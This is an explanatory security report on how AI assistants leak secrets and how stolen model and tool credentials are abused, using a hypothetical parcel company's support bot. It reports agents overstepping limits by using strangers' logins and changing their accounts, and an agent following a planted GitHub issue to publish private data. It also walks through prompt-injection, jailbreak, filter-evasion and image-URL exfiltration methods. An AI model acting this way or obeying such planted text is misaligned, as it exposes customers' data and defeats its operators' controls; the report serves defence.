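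These rates don't apply to commercial models. The researchers had trained the small models on code containing keys, whereas in ordinary training a key is one short string in a huge amount of text. So they also tested three models as released. Qwen3-27B produced two DeepSeek keys and a Google key, OpenAI's GPT-Codex 5.3 produced one DeepSeek key, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 produced two. All six matched strings in public files on GitHub. Memorisation is by far the most likely explanation, because a DeepSeek key typically has 35 characters and a model would almost never produce one by chance.

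For ethical reasons, Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether the six keys worked. There is some reason to doubt that the keys worked, because models memorise strings best when they recur across many files, and a key that many people have copied may well be a dummy from a tutorial or one its owner cancelled long ago. The six are also only examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often a model would produce a real key.

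A thief could have found these keys more easily on GitHub. Memorisation matters more if the training data was private or the owner has since deleted the file, because the model may still reproduce the key. Unlike a memorised home address, a memorised key can be cancelled, which makes it useless to a thief, but GitGuardian's retests suggest that many owners never cancel theirs.

### Hidden instructions and tool descriptions

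An application's users don't see the developer's standing instructions or the list of tools. But the model reads them in the same text as the user's message, and a cleverly worded message can get it to repeat them.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often prompt leaking attacks work. They chose 200 applications on each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, and platforms run by ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They sent each application a set of attack messages that security communities had published, and repeated every message ten times.

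The real instructions are secret, so the researchers needed a way to tell leaked instructions from invented ones. They asked the developer when they could. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten attempts gave consistent content and two researchers agreed after reading the logs separately. This test is reasonable but can still be wrong, because a model could make up similar plausible instructions every time.

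By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, or 89%. The rate ranged from 81% on the best platform to 93.5% on the worst. About 52% of the applications that leaked had instructions telling the model not to reveal them. Nobody knows how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak also had such instructions, so this figure alone doesn't show that the instructions are useless. But even if all 136 had them, about 80% of the applications with such instructions would still have leaked.

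Most leaks exposed the application's own logic, which is enough for a competitor to copy it. About 5% revealed details of its workflows and tools, such as their names and inputs, which an attacker could use to choose targets. Another 1.6%, or about 17 applications, revealed access secrets such as API keys. One popular travel planner had the key to a mapping service written into its instructions. Developers can prevent such leaks by keeping keys out of the model's context.

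Yang and colleagues also propose a defence, called AREA. As a model writes, a mechanism called attention gives different weights to different parts of the earlier text. In successful attacks on three open models, attention shifted from the developer's "do not reveal" instruction to the attacker's message, starting with the first text token of the reply. AREA adds a short series of numbers after the instruction, tuned to increase attention to the instruction while changing ordinary answers as little as possible.

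Leakage scores ran from 1 to 10, with lower being better. The instruction alone scored between 4.7 and 6.1, depending on the model. AREA brought this down to between 1.4 and 2.1 but made ordinary answers slightly worse. Two rival defences leaked even less but did much more damage to ordinary answers.

AREA did worse against an attacker who revised the messages over 90 rounds. The researchers helped this attacker by comparing the attempts with the true instructions and picking the best ones. The model then revealed much of the instructions' meaning, mostly in paraphrase. A real attacker wouldn't have that help, but Yang and colleagues describe AREA as a mitigation that offers no absolute guarantee. Tuning the numbers also requires the model's weights, so Larkfield couldn't do it for a model it rents.

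### The Moltbook scan

An AI agent that posts in public can publish its own hidden context. Moltbook is a forum, launched in January 2026, where people can take part only through their AI agents. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) scanned nine days of its posts and comments and found 572 matches for API key patterns, from 101 agents. At least one match had the format of an Anthropic key.

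The 572 matches could include dozens of working keys or none, because a pattern match shows only that a string looks like a key. The string could be a dummy or a key that has already been cancelled. Language models write the posts on Moltbook, and they may have invented some of the keys, since Zhao and colleagues' models produced many fake ones. The scan may also have counted some strings several times, because about half of the comments on Moltbook were exact duplicates. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that keyword-based detection can overcount or undercount.

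### Why telling a model to keep a secret isn't access control

A model can reveal a secret in its input even when instructed not to, because the instruction is only text, and the user's text also influences the answer. The instruction may work nearly every time, but an attacker can keep trying, and the secret is in the input on every attempt. With ordinary access control, a program checks the requester against a list of permissions and withholds the data if they don't match, however the request is worded. OWASP's Steve Wilson told Infosecurity Magazine that developers often assume models will protect private data by themselves (*OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*).

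Models are also poor at tracking which information belongs to whom, even when nobody is attacking them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which models summarised meetings between several parties and leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit privacy instructions. One likely reason is that developers mostly train models to talk to a single person.

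Another approach is to have a model decide who may see what. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), models applying permission rules to database questions tended either to leak data or to refuse people entitled to it. *ARBITER* (2025), a permission filter built on models small enough to run in-house, made the right decision 85% of the time. If Larkfield needed one decision in each of its thousand daily conversations, a filter with that accuracy would make 150 mistakes a day, though some would be needless refusals rather than leaks. Stronger models should do better, but Larkfield can look up the right answer in its order database, which records who placed each order.

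*Privacy Conductor* (2026) argues that a model shouldn't make this decision. Its design puts a gate between the model and the documents. The gate never reads the text of the request, so a persuasive message can't influence it.

### Another customer's parcel

Many assistants answer questions using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the model's input. The software typically converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetches the documents whose numbers are closest to those of the question. This ranks documents by relevance, regardless of who is asking. *Securing the Agent* (2026) tested such a search on several organisations' data without permission checks, and 98% to 100% of the test questions brought back another organisation's data.

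Suppose Larkfield gives its assistant a search over delivery notes. The customer with the late parcel writes that her order to Mill Lane hasn't arrived. The closest match is a note about another woman on Mill Lane, who is in hospital, so the courier left her parcel at number 14. The assistant mistakes the note for one about the customer, tells her the parcel is at number 14 and wishes her a speedy recovery. It has told a stranger where the other woman's parcel is, that she is ill and that her house is probably empty, even though nobody planted an instruction or tried to trick the model.

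Larkfield's server could have prevented this by checking permissions before the model read anything. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends separate checks on the person or item, the kind of data, and the individual fields, all outside the model and before the query runs. At Larkfield, the server would check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and that a support assistant may read delivery notes, and it would decide whether to hide fields such as remarks about suspected fraud. It should take the customer's identity from her login, because anyone can type someone else's name into a chat. The checks also have to come before any clarifying question. If the assistant asked whether she meant the Mrs Khan at number 14 or the one at number 40, it would already have revealed a customer's address.

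These checks work well, and they needn't make the search worse. In tests for *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a search of stored memories without permission limits put forbidden items into 82% of the texts it assembled for the model. The versions with permission checks let none through, including one that filtered the results after the search but before the model saw them. The design guarantees that result if the code is correct. The paper's own permission-checking designs also found about 30 percentage points more of the relevant records that users were entitled to see, presumably because other people's records no longer took up places in the results.

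Permission checks depend on accurate records of who owns what. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that they also don't stop an attacker from planting instructions in a document that the user is allowed to read. And they protect only one route to the data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that people can reconstruct most of a text from the numbers that represent it, so copying the search index in effect copies the documents.

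### Leaks from other users and earlier sessions

Sometimes an ordinary software bug gives one user another's data. In March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations, and the same bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, according to TechRadar's *When ChatGPT went down it might have taken your credit card details*. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* attributes the bug to an open-source library that handled stored data. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could go to the next person who asked for the same kind of information. Training the model differently would not have prevented this, because the bug was outside the model.

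Tool connections can have the same kind of bug. In June 2025 the work-management company Asana found that its MCP server could show users data from other organisations, and took the server offline, as UpGuard (2025) reports. Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025).

Agents with long-term memory can also carry secrets from one task into another, because they save notes from past work. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that receives an administrator's credential while debugging a test database and still has it days later, when someone asks it to work on the live system. Most safety tests miss this risk because they clear the agent's memory between tasks.

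*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied what agents do when a shared memory contains other people's logins. The memory held 763 past logins from different users in a set of simulated apps. Searches of the memory returned someone else's credential for 84.7% of the apps the agents needed, but the agents rarely used it. A harder test removed the user's own login and presented a single stranger's login as the user's. Seven agents used the stranger's login in 80% to 94% of runs, and in up to 43% of runs they changed something in the stranger's account.

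Labelling each credential with its owner's name cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 matched runs, but it also made each model fail a few tasks when the memory held no other users' credentials. Labelling is an easy way to prevent honest mistakes, but the model still reads other users' credentials and could reveal them to someone who asked cleverly. A safer approach is to keep those credentials out of the model's input. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which separating users' memories, filtering the search by owner, and checking ownership of the results each blocked this kind of leak.

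### Filters and data minimisation

A company can also use an output filter to scan a model's answers before users see them. These filters are best at catching secrets with a fixed format, such as API keys, although an attacker may get around them by asking for the key in a disguised form. Facts are harder to catch because a model can phrase them in many ways. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested a filter that blocked word-for-word copying from private documents in *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026). Copying of 20-token passages of text fell to zero, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting them to the model's answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

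Filters on incoming messages can also miss attacks. Liu and colleagues describe a filter that blocked English-language attempts to extract private data, but 7.5% of attempts in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili still caused leaks.

Data minimisation means giving the model less to reveal, for example by removing names, replacing them with pseudonyms, or sending only the part of a record needed to answer the question. To tell a customer when her parcel will come, Larkfield's assistant needs only the parcel's status and expected date. If the server sends just those, even a mix-up between two customers on Mill Lane reveals very little.

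Minimisation can make a system less useful, though. In one study in Liu and colleagues' survey, removing names and similar details reduced the share of relevant documents that the search found by up to 35%. Minimisation also can't remove the information needed to answer the question. If the customer asks which address the parcel is going to, the assistant has to read an address, and Larkfield has to rely on the permission check to make sure it is hers.

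## What can a thief do with a stolen key?

A stolen key lets a thief do whatever its owner could have done with it. With Larkfield's key, that means asking a model questions while Larkfield pays for the answers. Some keys also give access to stored files, or to models that the public can't use. Thieves have resold stolen access, and have used it to chat and to make sexual images of celebrities. At least one group has tried to get someone else's model to run attacks on other computers.

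### Free use of a model

The cloud-security company Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" and published the first report of it. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes attackers who broke into a server running vulnerable web software, took the cloud credentials they found there, and used them to reach Claude models through the victim's cloud account. Their script could check credentials for ten AI services without asking a model any real questions. It sent a deliberately faulty request, and the type of error showed whether the credential gave access to the model.

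The attackers also checked whether the victim was recording prompts and answers. Brucato found signs that they were using a relay program whose developers say it won't use Amazon cloud keys if recording is switched on. The developers' stated reason is "privacy". Recording may therefore deter some thieves as well as help to catch them.

LLMjacking requests rose tenfold in July 2024, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*. The number of internet addresses involved had only doubled over the first half of the year, so a few heavy users could account for much of the rise. The news site CyberInsider reported that most of the prompts were for role-play. Many of the attacks came from countries under sanctions, such as Russia, where the big AI companies restrict access, so a stolen key gave users there access they couldn't easily buy.

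### Harmful images in a customer's name

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate images that its rules forbid. It sued ten unidentified people that December and calls the network behind the images Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the members into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools; providers adapted them and supplied them to others, often for money; and users made the images.

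Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes how the scheme worked. A user typed a description of an image into a simple program, which sent it to the network's relay. The relay passed it with a stolen key to Microsoft's image service, which accepted it as a customer's request. The program tried to stop Microsoft's software from rewriting prompts to make them safer. It also reported when a filter rejected a prompt, so users could learn by trial and error what would get through. The relay could strip out the hidden data that identified an image as AI-made. Microsoft says the defendants generated thousands of harmful images.

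In this kind of impersonation, the provider mistakes the thief for the customer. When Microsoft confirms that an account is abusing the service, it emails the customer, and it may suspend the account if the abuse is severe or continues. Microsoft's standard contract makes customers responsible for any use that breaks the agreement. If Larkfield's key were used in such a scheme, Larkfield might first learn of the theft when its provider accused it of making pornography. It could also lose its support assistant while it disputed the accusation. Its best evidence would probably be the provider's records, if they showed requests from unfamiliar addresses.

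Microsoft doesn't know exactly how the network obtained all the keys, though it says members collected exposed credentials from public sources. The victims included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft obtained a court order and seized a website the network relied on, and some suspected members then emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One sender, who may have been a rival with a reason to exaggerate, claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

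These are Microsoft's allegations in a civil case. Microsoft says three of the seven users it was still suing had gained unlawful access but didn't seem to have made anything that broke the content rules.

### Files and private models

Some keys give access to a company's data as well as a model, as Leon found with Google's map keys. Cloud credentials can expose even more. In May 2026, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity reported that a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had published credentials for several highly privileged government cloud accounts and many of the agency's internal systems.

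Other keys give access to many models. On July 13, 2025, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) published a script on GitHub that contained a key for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Anyone who copied the key could use at least 52 of xAI's language models, according to Quartz's *A DOGE staffer just leaked access to xAI’s AI brain*. The key was soon gone from the script, but it still worked the next day, CPO Magazine reported.

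Quartz names only one of the models, grok-4-0709, which is a version of Grok 4. xAI had launched Grok 4 publicly a few days earlier, so a thief using the key for that model would have saved money but learned no secret. CPO Magazine describes the 52 models as in development and says xAI used many of them in its Grok chatbot. Any that xAI hadn't released would have been more valuable to a competitor.

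An earlier xAI leak was probably more serious. In May 2025 KrebsOnSecurity reported that an xAI employee had left a key on GitHub for two months. The key gave access to private models that xAI appeared to have customised for internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter/X. If xAI had trained the models on confidential documents, someone with the key might have been able to extract parts of the text.

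### Resale through relays

A thief who can't use all the access a key provides can sell the rest. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a supply chain for selling access. Bots scan the internet for AI servers that accept requests from anyone. Two to eight hours later, on average, other machines test what those servers can do. A marketplace then sells access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. Cohen and Fogel, who work for the AI-security company Pillar Security, trace the operation to one person using an alias.

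Many of the targets had no key to steal, because their owners had put a model server on the internet without requiring one. An exposed server that runs an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) can't supply answers from Claude. Either the marketplace had another source for the models it advertised, such as stolen keys or exposed gateways to paid accounts, or it was cheating its buyers.

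Pillar's evidence comes from decoy servers, which recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, or about 972 a day. That suggests attackers find exposed servers quickly, but it doesn't show how many real companies lost anything. By late January, a group separate from the marketplace operation produced 60% of the traffic. It was looking for exposed MCP servers, probably as a way into the systems behind them.

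The relays that Unit 42 described in 2026 depend more on stolen keys. A buyer pays anonymously for the seller's own credits and sends prompts to the relay. The relay picks a key from its pool, converts the request to the provider's format, and returns the answer. If a victim cancels one key, the relay can switch to another, and the buyer may not notice. Unit 42 says relays can make tens of millions of requests a day. Many buyers are developers who want cheaper access, while others use relays to collect answers for distillation.

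### What a relay can do to its buyers

A relay accepts requests and returns answers in the provider's usual format, so its buyers can't easily tell which model replied. Unit 42 warns that a relay may send their prompts to an inferior model. It may also search the prompts for data that would help someone steal from the buyers.

SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* (August 2026) describes an accident that shows how much a relay's operator can see. Somebody found a decoy model server and added it to a service that offered "free" models. A real coding agent then connected to the decoy and sent it the session history, the names of its working directories, output from the file system and a list of its tools. The decoy requested no tool calls, but a malicious operator could have, and an agent that followed such requests without checking them might have run commands on its user's computer.

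If a Larkfield developer bought cheap access for a coding assistant, the seller's relay might receive the company's source code and any credentials the assistant read. The seller could then take Larkfield's keys, and other buyers could end up using them.

### Relays without stolen keys

*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies relay software that turns free AI access meant for a website or app into an API that other software can call. It cites an example from the web-hosting company Vercel, in which one project used the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot to power coding tools. A stranger could do the same with Larkfield's assistant. Larkfield would pay for the text tokens, and cancelling its key would only make its own assistant stop working.

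Hou and colleagues examined 100 GitHub projects by hand and found 76 that qualified. They used these to design a wider search, which produced 5,032 candidates. Code analysis and an AI coding tool narrowed these to 510, of which the researchers confirmed 507 by hand. Merging the two sets and removing duplicates left 513 projects, which contained 1,588 separate routes by which a request could reach a model, across 64 AI services. The researchers rechecked 100 rejected candidates and found two that belonged in the set. At that rate, about 90 of the roughly 4,500 rejected candidates would belong in it.

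About 83% of the routes imitated the messages that a website or app normally sends to its own server. Others operated a real browser or the company's own app. On 304 routes, the software could choose between accounts or rotate through them, so an operator with many free accounts could combine their allowances. Just over half the projects used at least one of the free websites for DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT.

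Developers created 93% of the projects in 2026, which suggests rapid growth, although older projects may have disappeared from GitHub before the search. The number of projects is also a poor measure of how much people use them. Half had at most one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, while the ten most popular had 89% of all the stars.

The study excludes routes that rely only on paid subscriptions or developer APIs, so it doesn't measure the use of stolen API keys. Most of what it found is better described as breaking a service's rules than as theft. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access or account sharing. But a relay operator can get the same product from free accounts or stolen keys, so blocking one source may make the other more valuable.

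### Attacks that run on someone else's model

A thief can also use stolen access to attack other people. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an automated agent that researchers at the security company Symantec discovered in the summer of 2026. Its operators mistook a Symantec decoy for an unprotected model and sent it their full instructions.

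The model's instructions were to find new targets, break into them, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The model could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval and had about 74 tools. Because commercial models often refuse such work, the instructions included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get a model to ignore its safety rules. One part described reading other people's key files as ordinary software development.

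A day later, the decoy received a request from a different address to decode a hidden command, a script for installing mining software that seems to have been written for camera servers. The decoy carried out neither request, so Symantec learned what the operators wanted but not whether their agent worked. The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests while Symantec was watching, but most were scans, attempts with stolen API keys, and searches for exposed settings files, so the total is not a count of this agent's attacks.

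Besides saving the attacker money, using a stolen key makes the provider's records point to the victim. If the provider bans the account, the attacker can move to another. An agent that steals credentials as it goes could find its own replacements.

### Speaking as the service

To message Larkfield's customers as Larkfield, a thief needs a credential for one of its messaging tools, such as the access token for the support mailbox. A model key alone isn't enough, because the provider returns each answer to whoever sent the request.

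With that token, the thief could read the complaint about the late parcel and reply from Larkfield's real address. The reply could quote the order number, apologise for the delay, and ask the customer to pay $3 for redelivery on a page that collects card details. Checking the sender's address wouldn't help her, because the address is genuine. Larkfield could cancel the token as soon as it found out, but it would still have to work out which customers had received false messages and persuade them that its next message was real.

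Companies often store these credentials alongside their AI systems because AI assistants need them to work. The security company Sekoia set up a decoy copy of Flowise, a platform for building AI applications, and recorded an intruder who stole its credentials and then tried to misuse its AI agent.

### What thefts have cost

A three-person startup faced bankruptcy after someone obtained its API key and ran up about $82,000 in Google charges in 48 hours, heise online reported. The startup usually paid about $180 a month for Google services, so the charges equaled roughly 38 years of normal bills.

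Providers bill after use, so a customer without a spending cap or an alert may not notice a theft until the bill arrives. A theft at the same rate that lasted a full monthly billing cycle would have cost more than $1.2 million.

Unit 42's figure of nearly $1 million is also for charges that thieves actually ran up. But Unit 42 refers to "cases", so the total may cover more than one victim.

Other widely repeated figures are estimates of what an attack could cost. Brucato's $46,000 a day is a worst case for the Claude 2 models of 2024. It assumes that a thief uses the full quota of 500,000 text tokens a minute in each of four cloud regions all day, at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens, which comes to $46,080. Brucato doesn't report a victim who lost that much. CyberInsider's later figure of more than $100,000 a day is also a security vendor's estimate. The startup's loss of $41,000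 a day suggests that Brucato's worst case was realistic, though the models and prices were different.

Even the measured figures are bills at the provider's normal prices, and a thief makes less than the victim owes. At the discounts Cohen and Fogel describe, $82,000 of access would sell for about $33,000 to $49,000. The victim may also pay less than the full bill if the provider agrees to cancel some of the charges. In its lawsuit over Storm-2139, Microsoft states only that its losses exceeded the $5,000 legal threshold for its computer-fraud claim, and leaves the amount to be proved at trial.

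Nobody knows what a typical theft costs. The published cases are probably much larger than average, because huge bills are more likely to be noticed and reported. Larkfield spends about $73 a day on its assistant. A thief who used another $7 a day would cost it more than $2,500 a year, and Larkfield might attribute the increase to a few more customers asking about their parcels.

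## Why are over-privileged tool connections dangerous?

A tool connection is over-privileged if it permits things the assistant's task doesn't need. The extra access usually causes no trouble, so people have little reason to remove it, and it is still there for a thief to use.

### Three kinds of excess

Larkfield could easily have all three of OWASP's causes of excessive agency: excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy.

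Larkfield's assistant has to answer customers' emails. The ready-made mail connection its developers installed can also forward old messages and write to any address. Nobody there asked for those functions, which came with the package.

A tool can have the right function but excessive permissions. For example, an assistant may need to look up orders only for the customer it is talking to. If the lookup tool logs in to the database with an account that can read every order, it has more access than the task requires.

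Excessive autonomy means the model's request takes effect without anyone approving it. Larkfield wants the assistant to refund delivery charges of a few dollars. If Larkfield's server pays any amount the model requests, it will pay a mistaken request for $5,000.

Fixing one excess leaves the others in place. If Larkfield requires a manager to approve large refunds, the assistant can still read every address in the database, and few companies would think to require approval for reading. Approving every operation isn't practical either. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one user request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations in the background.

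An over-privileged assistant can also do damage without an attacker. It might misread "cancel the second one" and cancel the wrong order, which is a less specific mistake than a thief would need it to make.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described this mistake in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*, with a story about a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept statistics about its own use. Users could also name a file where it would put debugging information. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

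A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is induced to use it on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. In Hardy's example, the compiler hadn't been hacked, and the operating system correctly checked that the compiler could write to the folder, but nothing checked whether the person asking could. Hardy's remedy was to attach permission to the request, so that a user who names a file must also supply the right to write to it.

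*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) applies Hardy's idea to AI agents that hold broad authority and take instructions from untrusted sources. A model is in some ways a worse deputy than the compiler, because it receives everything as one sequence of text tokens, whereas the compiler received the file name in a place reserved for file names.

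Developers mark which parts of the text came from whom and train models to prioritise the owner's instructions. But models learn this priority from examples, as a strong tendency that unusual wording can override. Kenney and colleagues cite a benchmark of ten defences against prompt injection in which none proved robust.

Even a much better model would face a hard judgement, because a useful assistant has to act on some of what it reads. A customer's message may include an instruction that Larkfield wants the assistant to follow, such as "Please leave it with my neighbour". The model has to decide which requests the writer is entitled to make, and it often can't tell from the text alone.

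A thief can also keep trying. If a model ignores hostile messages 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, a thief who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### An attack on the support assistant

Suppose customers can log in to Larkfield's website and message the assistant, which can search the whole order database and send email to any address. A thief opens an account, buys a $4 bell, and writes to ask when it will arrive. The thief adds a paragraph below the question, posing as Larkfield's delivery company. In it, the thief asks for the names and addresses on all of this week's orders and gives an email address for lost-parcel claims.

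Larkfield's server adds its standing instructions and passes everything to the model. The model should treat the second paragraph as text written by a customer, but it treats it as instructions instead.

The model sends a request to search for the week's orders. The server runs the search with the assistant's own credential, which gives access to every order, and the database returns 2,000 records. The model then sends a request to email the list to the claims address. The server sends the email because the assistant's job includes sending email, and the thief receives 2,000 home addresses.

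Now suppose the assistant has read-only access to only the logged-in customer's record. The thief sends the same message, and the model makes the same mistake and requests the same search. But the server uses an access token that covers only the thief's account, so the search returns only the thief's single order. The model can still send messages to the claims address, but it has no other customer's data to include.

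The attack fails at the lookup because access is limited to one customer. Read-only access alone would not have stopped it, because the thief only wanted to read. It would have mattered if the message had asked for a refund or a change of delivery address.

The narrow access token gives less protection if the hostile text arrives in a genuine customer's conversation. For example, a courier's note on her parcel could contain the same request. The token would then cover her record, and the unrestricted email function could still send her address to the thief. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, told ReversingLabs that limiting a fooled agent to one record has "turned a breach into a log entry". The customer might still consider it a breach, but exposing one record is much better than exposing 2,000.

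### Two demonstrations

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack of this kind on GitHub's official MCP server, the program that lets a model work with a GitHub account. Its researchers set up an account with a public project and some private ones. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public project, and the researchers posted one containing instructions for an AI agent. Then, acting as the owner, they asked Claude Opus 4 to look at the project's open issues.

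The agent read the planted issue, followed its instructions to read the private projects, and published what it found in a proposed change to the public project. This included the names of private projects, the fictional owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

All three excesses contributed. The agent could publish changes when it only needed to read issues, and its access token covered private projects unrelated to the request. The agent's software asked for approval of each tool call by default, but Invariant pointed out that many users choose "Always Allow". The server did what a valid access token allowed, and Invariant found no bug in GitHub's code that GitHub could simply fix. Invariant sold software for controlling agents, so it had a commercial interest in the result, but the weakness it showed is easy to understand and needs no unusual configuration.

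EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and company files. The attacker only had to send an employee an email, which the employee didn't need to open. The email's instructions were written as if for the human recipient, which got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot's search could put the email into the model's input next to confidential documents.

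The planted text contained instructions for the model to put the most sensitive information it had into an image's web address. A browser fetches images automatically and includes the address in its request, so displaying Copilot's answer would also send the secret. Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites, but the researchers found an approved Microsoft service that would pass the request to an outside server.

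EchoLeak shows the limits of per-user permissions. Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, but that didn't prevent the attack. An employee at a large company may have access to thousands of documents, and a question about one of them doesn't require access to the rest. The attack sent data out by having a picture displayed, and few people would count that as a tool that can send data.

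Both attacks were demonstrations. Invariant attacked an account it had created. Microsoft said EchoLeak had affected no customers and fixed it before Aim published it. The demonstrations show that the attacks worked on real products, but not how often criminals try them.

### Who holds the credentials

A model usually doesn't hold the credentials for its tools. The MCP server that connects it to a mailbox, for example, needs its own key or access token, which developers often leave in a settings file. In 2025 the security company Astrix examined more than 5,000 open-source MCP servers and found that 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on long-lived ones such as API keys, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

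OAuth is the standard behind the screens where users allow an app to read their calendar. The user logs in to the calendar service, sees a list of permissions and agrees. The service gives the app an access token with those permissions, so the app never receives the user's password. The access token may expire within an hour, but the service often also issues a refresh token, which the app can exchange for new access tokens. The user's consent, or grant, can therefore last for months after the user has forgotten about it. A thief who copies the refresh token may also be able to keep renewing access.

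OAuth can preserve differences in users' access because each grant belongs to a particular person. But many companies find it simpler to create one service account for the assistant and use it for everybody. That account needs enough access for the most demanding user, so every request reaches the database with that much access. The database can't distinguish a new customer's requests from those of Larkfield's finance director, and Larkfield can't tell them apart in the database's logs unless it separately records who was using the assistant at the time.

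Hiding the credential from the model doesn't solve this. Kenney and colleagues at the software company Corvic AI tested a vault that the company makes. An agent names the connection it wants, and the vault attaches the credential to the outgoing request. In September 2026 they ran 16 checks, such as looking for the credential in files the agent's code could read and testing whether the vault would send it to an unrelated website. The vault passed all 16.

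The researchers also scored eight threats with and without the vault, with 25 the worst possible score. The vault reduced the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but reduced the score for an over-privileged connection only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgements, and the 16 checks are a small test of their employer's product. The reasoning behind the second score is sound, though, because an access token that permits deletion still permits it when the vault attaches the token. The researchers recommend individual OAuth grants over shared administrator access, for much the same reason that Hardy wanted permission to be sent with the request.

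### The stolen Drift access tokens

A thief who copies an access token can use it directly, without deceiving a model. In August 2025, attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Salesloft, which owned Drift, later said that the attackers had been in its GitHub account between March and June. From there they reached Drift's cloud systems, which held customers' access tokens.

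Many of those customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where companies keep records of their own customers. According to Google's threat-intelligence team, the attackers exported data from Salesforce accounts from August 8 to at least August 18. They searched the data for more credentials, including Amazon cloud keys and passwords. Google also found that they had used access tokens from Drift's email connection to read a small number of Google mailboxes. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Salesforce connection's access tokens on August 20. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

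The victims included several security companies, among them Unit 42's parent, Palo Alto Networks. Their passwords and login checks couldn't stop the theft, because an access token represents a login that has already happened. The requests appeared to Salesforce to come from an app the customer had approved.

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, was another victim. The attackers copied the text of its customer support cases, where customers had sometimes pasted logs, passwords and keys. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them, though it had seen no suspicious use of them. A chat agent that collects sales enquiries probably doesn't need to export a company's support history, and narrower permissions would have given the attackers less to search.

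The attackers stole data on a large scale, though nobody has a reliable total for what the theft cost. They needed Drift's stored access but not its chatbot, so an assistant that never fell for a prompt injection would have been just as exposed.

### The Binance theft

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026, after using one of the company's own AI tools to get closer to its wallets. Binance's report, quoted in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), described a months-long campaign whose methods included "compromised internal AI tooling".

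The campaign began in June, when an engineer on the wallet team downloaded malware while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned who else worked on the wallets. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive of a fake company, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

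On October 20 the attackers used that engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they worked from one developer's computer with credentials stolen from the other, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*. They ran a malicious script against the service that signs transactions, took 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes, and were still withdrawing funds almost four hours after the first theft.

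Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, says the company had found no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked. The thieves apparently didn't need copies of the keys, because they could get a service that was authorized to sign transactions to sign theirs. The signing service was therefore a confused deputy too, though it was ordinary software with no language model.

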